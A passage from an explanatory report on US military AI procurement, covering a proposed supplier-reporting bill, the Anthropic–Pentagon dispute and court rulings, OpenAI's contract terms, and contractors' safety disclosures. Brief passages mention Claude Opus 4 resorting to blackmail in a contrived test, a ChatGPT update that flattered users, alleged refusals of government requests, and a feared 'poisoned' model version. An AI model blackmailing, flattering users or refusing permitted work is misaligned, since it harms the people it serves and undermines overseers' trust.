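- report material vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of discovering that the problem is material; and
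- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete.

Gillibrand argues that the Pentagon is moving towards deploying very powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails". Banks emphasises spies and insiders, and says that to stop them, the Pentagon needs to see more of what its suppliers are doing. The bill would also use the Pentagon's buying power to set some rules before Congress agrees on any for the whole industry. Reporting is likely to cost little for a firm with a contract of that size. A false certificate could also expose the firm to a suit under the False Claims Act if the certificate mattered to the government's decision to pay.

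As a safety measure, however, the bill has several weaknesses. It mainly addresses security problems such as theft and evasion. A firm whose classifier mistook snowy trucks for launchers would have to report the fault only if it counted as a material vulnerability or as worrying behaviour, which would depend largely on how the Pentagon wrote the rules. A start-up with a $20 million contract for drone software would fall below the threshold and not have to report at all. This spares small firms the paperwork, even though their drones can also kill people.

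The seven-day deadline runs from when the company discovers that a problem is material, so a firm that never investigates a strange result may never have to report it. The warning condition in *Boyle* has the same flaw. Congress could fix the deadline by making it run from when an engineer first records the problem, but this would produce many more reports about faults that turn out to be trivial.

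Someone in the Pentagon also has to read the reports. If each of ten companies sent an updated certificate every 90 days, officials would receive about 40 a year, plus any incident reports. A few technically competent people could manage that, but the department has not filled the posts it already has for responsible AI. The Pentagon would also need to guard the detailed accounts of how each company protects its models, because foreign spies would want them.

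The Banks–Gillibrand bill was still a proposal in October. Sponsors of defence bills of this size often try to attach them to the annual defence authorisation act, and the act for fiscal year 2027 is the nearest opportunity. A statute would have a large advantage over the tenets and most of the Pentagon's own safety rules, because the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it. The usual objection is that statutes are slow to change, so a definition of dangerous AI behaviour written in 2026 could be outdated within two years. The bill partly avoids this problem by leaving the details to regulations, but that lets a department under orders to move fast decide how much its suppliers must tell it.

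## What happened when suppliers set their own limits

Congress has not yet decided how much AI suppliers must tell the Pentagon, but one supplier, Anthropic, has already tried to set its own limits. It refused to allow two uses of its AI model, Claude, and in 2026 the Pentagon excluded the company from defence work. The lawsuits that followed made emails and internal memos public, so the case shows unusually clearly what supplier behaviour the Pentagon rewards.

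### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out mostly undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

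Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for work including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would select and attack targets without a person involved. During those years the Pentagon did not treat the two limits as a security risk.

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office also runs the Barrier Removal Board.

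Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite". He described Anthropic's concerns as "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

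Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal papers on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

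### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and courts enforce them, but nobody elects an AI company's executives. If every supplier added its own rules, the limits on a military unit would depend partly on whose software it used. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises the only brief that supported the government in the appeal. According to the brief, decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

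There is also the practical argument that commanders need to know before an operation whether their software will work. Michael told the court that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for a company to answer the phone. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, reports that the appeal record describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence.

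A ban on "fully autonomous" weapons would also have been hard to apply. Under Directive 3000.09, the same launcher can fall into different classes depending on how a crew uses it. A private contract that defined autonomy differently would have given officers a second definition to interpret.

Anthropic replied that it did not want a say in military operations. Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowing how "these particular models behave", including how they fail. He thought Claude could not yet run lethal autonomous weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He objected to mass surveillance partly because he thought existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and partly because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

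The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do so. But the argument does not by itself justify stopping other contractors from using Claude. To justify that, the Pentagon needed to show that Claude was a risk even inside another company's product.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August.

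She found that the Pentagon had given up much of its original explanation. In his memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a Claude model on a national security system, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a later version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect.

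The statute before Judge Lin defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She held that this meant covert acts, not open disagreement over a contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with the company.

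The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion under the other statute by 2 votes to 1 on 25 September. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean deceptive or subversive conduct, like the words around it, because otherwise the government could blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith.

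Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, but the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin thought it was punishing public criticism. The appeals court concluded that Anthropic lost its place because it refused a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing a deal after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. The difference matters to a supplier deciding whether to mention a safety problem, because if the appeals court is right, a firm can speak freely as long as it accepts the contract terms.

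Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and no decision was public at that point.

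The exclusion remains in force. Contractors have been asked to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products, and it is unclear whether the exclusion covers, for example, accounting software that uses Claude. National Law Review predicts that some firms will remove Claude entirely to be safe.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, reproduce the terms OpenAI published. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", but the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract also cites Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification,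 validation, and testing" before deployment.

These sentences add very little under the current directive. The first forbids only what another rule already forbids, and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. The second repeats a duty the Pentagon already has.

They would matter more if the Pentagon weakened the directive, which it is supposed to be updating. OpenAI claims the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so its systems would still have to meet the 2023 standard. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, said the company meant "applicable law" to be the law at the time of signing. The date in the clause somewhat supports this reading, since there would be little reason to include it if later versions also applied.

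Howard and Versweyveld argue that the clause describes the directive but promises nothing. They cite a line of Supreme Court cases in which contracts did not protect people from later changes in the law. In a 1911 case, a couple lost the lifetime railway passes they had received as compensation for injuries, because Congress had since banned free passes. They add that OpenAI could have asked for a "freezing clause", which holds a contract to the law as it stood at signing, but that the published terms do not contain one.

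The court cases are less conclusive than the point about wording. They show that a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law. But a weaker directive would not make careful testing illegal, so the Pentagon could promise one supplier that it would keep testing to the old standard. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), which Howard and Versweyveld also cite, the government was free to change the rules but was liable for breaking its contracts. It therefore matters whether OpenAI's clause is a promise, and a sentence that begins "Per DoD Directive 3000.09" reads more like a description.

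| If the Pentagon drops a testing rule | What it owes OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The clause describes the directive | Whatever testing the new directive requires |
| The clause promises the 2023 standard | The old testing, for OpenAI's systems only |

Even a binding promise might not be much protection. OpenAI may have no way of knowing that officials had skipped a test, and it would struggle to show that the omission had cost it money. Cutting off the service instead would conflict with President Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs agencies not to let suppliers disable AI that troops depend on. A better clause would set out the testing requirements in full, state that they still apply if policy changes, and entitle the supplier to see the results.

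### A limit on use is not the same as a reliable product

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about what Claude could be used for, which is mostly a separate question from how well it works. A company could forbid every controversial use and still sell a model that invents fuel figures, while a company that accepts any lawful use could spend a year testing its model in the snow.

But some precautions do both, as the earlier example of a classifier that finds missile launchers in drone video shows:

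| Precaution | Type | Possible conflict with the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Contract forbids use in snow | Limit on use | Breaches the "any lawful use" policy |
| Developers add snowy images to the training data | Engineering | None |
| Model gives no label when an image is unlike its training data | Both | The supplier has trained it not to perform a task |
| Supplier can withdraw a version with a dangerous fault | Both | The supplier could deny the military its software |

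The third precaution is good engineering, since a classifier that reports when it cannot identify a vehicle is safer than one that labels every vehicle regardless. Yet under the appeals court's reading of "manipulate", a change to the product counts whatever the supplier's reason for it. National Law Review makes a similar point about ordinary commercial software, which suppliers can update remotely or cut off if a customer does not pay. The Pentagon is unlikely to blacklist a company for a feature that it ordered and tested itself. A supplier that wants to add such a feature now has a strong reason to get written approval first, which would also help it under *Boyle*, the ruling that protects contractors who build what the government approved.

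Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a warning about reliability. This makes it more worrying that Michael's memo listed as an aggravating factor that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. He later explained that this referred to a comment an Anthropic executive had made to another software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the law or morality, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

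Engineers need to ask how customers use their products. Before the attack on Dhahran, officials wrongly assumed that nobody ran a Patriot battery for days on end. A supplier that had asked the crews might have found out in time that some did. If companies learn that such questions can count against them, some will ask fewer of them.

### Is there evidence that suppliers have become less careful?

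Some contractors and AI employees have expressed concern about the government's actions, but nobody has published figures on whether suppliers run fewer tests or report fewer faults than they did before February 2026. Trade associations for government contractors told Judge Lin that their members worried about similar treatment. In another brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks. Both groups were supporting Anthropic and making predictions.

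However, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. The tests would have continued even if the contract had dropped a restriction. NSPM-11 still directs agencies to buy reliable AI, so a firm that accepts the Pentagon's terms can compete on good test results if officials choose to reward them.

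The Pentagon has since contracted with seven other vendors, and the law firm Jones Walker proposes comparing their models' safeguards on classified networks with those in their commercial versions. If the safeguards on classified networks are much weaker, that would suggest the problem goes beyond one company. If they are about as strong but work differently, Anthropic's restrictions look like one reasonable approach among several. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because the details are not public.

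The commercial version of Anthropic's Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the government version, only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot intervene. Anthropic sees neither the scores nor the prompts. Secrecy is an obvious reason for this arrangement, and a safeguard that interrupted an intelligence analyst could itself do harm. But as a result, even a company known for caution learns about failures in military use only if the military reports them.

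### Staff, investors and civilian customers

Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its business was elsewhere. It told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", including 50 to 100 per cent of what it earned from defence contractors and related clients. But the appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A start-up that sold only targeting software would probably have gone bankrupt.

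Some civilian customers, however, passed the Pentagon's pressure on to Anthropic rather than pushing it towards caution. Hegseth's original order had threatened their own military business, and more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic to express, in its words, "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to weapons.

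The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, and from investors including Omidyar Network. The first of these briefs came in mid-March, after OpenAI had announced its own deal, so the briefs could not have influenced that deal. The appeals court still ruled against Anthropic.

Staff pressure has worked before, at least for a while. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against its work on Maven, the Pentagon's object-detection programme. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. Other suppliers continued the Maven work, so the protest had less effect on the Pentagon's purchases than on what Google sold.

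Lockheed Martin is less exposed to this kind of pressure. Its main customers are governments, and its engineers knew when they joined that it makes weapons. They may care just as much about whether a missile hits the right truck, but they are more likely to raise concerns inside the company than to resign publicly.

### What the contractors publish

Published policies are the other obvious place to look for limits that suppliers set themselves. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, BAE Systems, Palantir and Anduril publish much less about the safety of their AI than the leading civilian developers do about theirs:

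| | The five contractors | Leading civilian developers |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Yes, in varying detail | Yes, often with stated risk thresholds |
| Named responsible officer | At some firms | At some firms |
| Test results | Mainly announcements of successful trials | Long reports on most major models, including failures |
| Incident reports | No regular reports apparent | Occasional |
| Outside review | Little that is public | Some testing by outside groups before release |

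Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman have both endorsed the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, and Northrop Grumman has had a chief of responsible technology. BAE Systems has a general product safety policy. Palantir has written the most. It has a team of privacy and civil liberties engineers, consults outside experts on those subjects, and has published guidance on how to test AI. This work is mostly about privacy and method, and doesn't include how often a particular product misidentifies a vehicle. Anduril's founders have argued, largely in essays and interviews, that a person should remain accountable for the use of force.

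It is hard to hold firms to these statements, because "We build reliable AI" does not commit them to an error rate, a number of trials or a date. None of the five appears to regularly publish error rates for an AI system that troops are using. The public has learned more from the Pentagon's test office, whose annual reports have described faults in the F-35 and other weapons.

Civilian developers usually publish a "system card" with a major model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, reported that the model often resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. It also disclosed that an outside group, Apollo Research, had advised against releasing an early version. That spring OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too eager to agree with users, and publicly admitted that some of its testers had felt something was wrong before the release. A comparable admission from a maker of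 targeting software would be very surprising.

The civilian record has large gaps too. Companies choose most of their own tests, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a model card. State laws now require some disclosure from the largest developers, so the difference partly reflects legal duties as well as corporate attitudes. These reports also mostly cover commercial models, and the same companies publish far less about what they sell to the military.

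A published policy is also poor evidence of what a company does. The inquiry into the Nimrod crash concluded that BAE Systems had failed to establish an effective culture of safety and ethical conduct, a failure its website would not have revealed. A firm with no published policy might have excellent engineers. Policies are more useful when they contain something an outsider can check later, such as a promise to repeat old tests after every retraining.

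Contractors have legitimate reasons for not publishing some of their systems' failures. An enemy that knew a classifier failed in snow could wait for snow to attack. Export controls restrict the release of technical data, and many Pentagon contracts forbid the firm to release even unclassified information about the work without an official's written approval. A contractor that wanted to publish its failures would therefore often need permission from the customer, which may be just as embarrassed by them.

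However, some safety information need not be secret. A company could name the executive who can stop a delivery on safety grounds, state how many times that person did so last year, and disclose whether anyone outside the project reviews its test plans. It could report the number of safety incidents without describing the weapons involved. The Pentagon could approve such a report for all its large suppliers at once, so that no firm would look worse than its rivals just for being candid.
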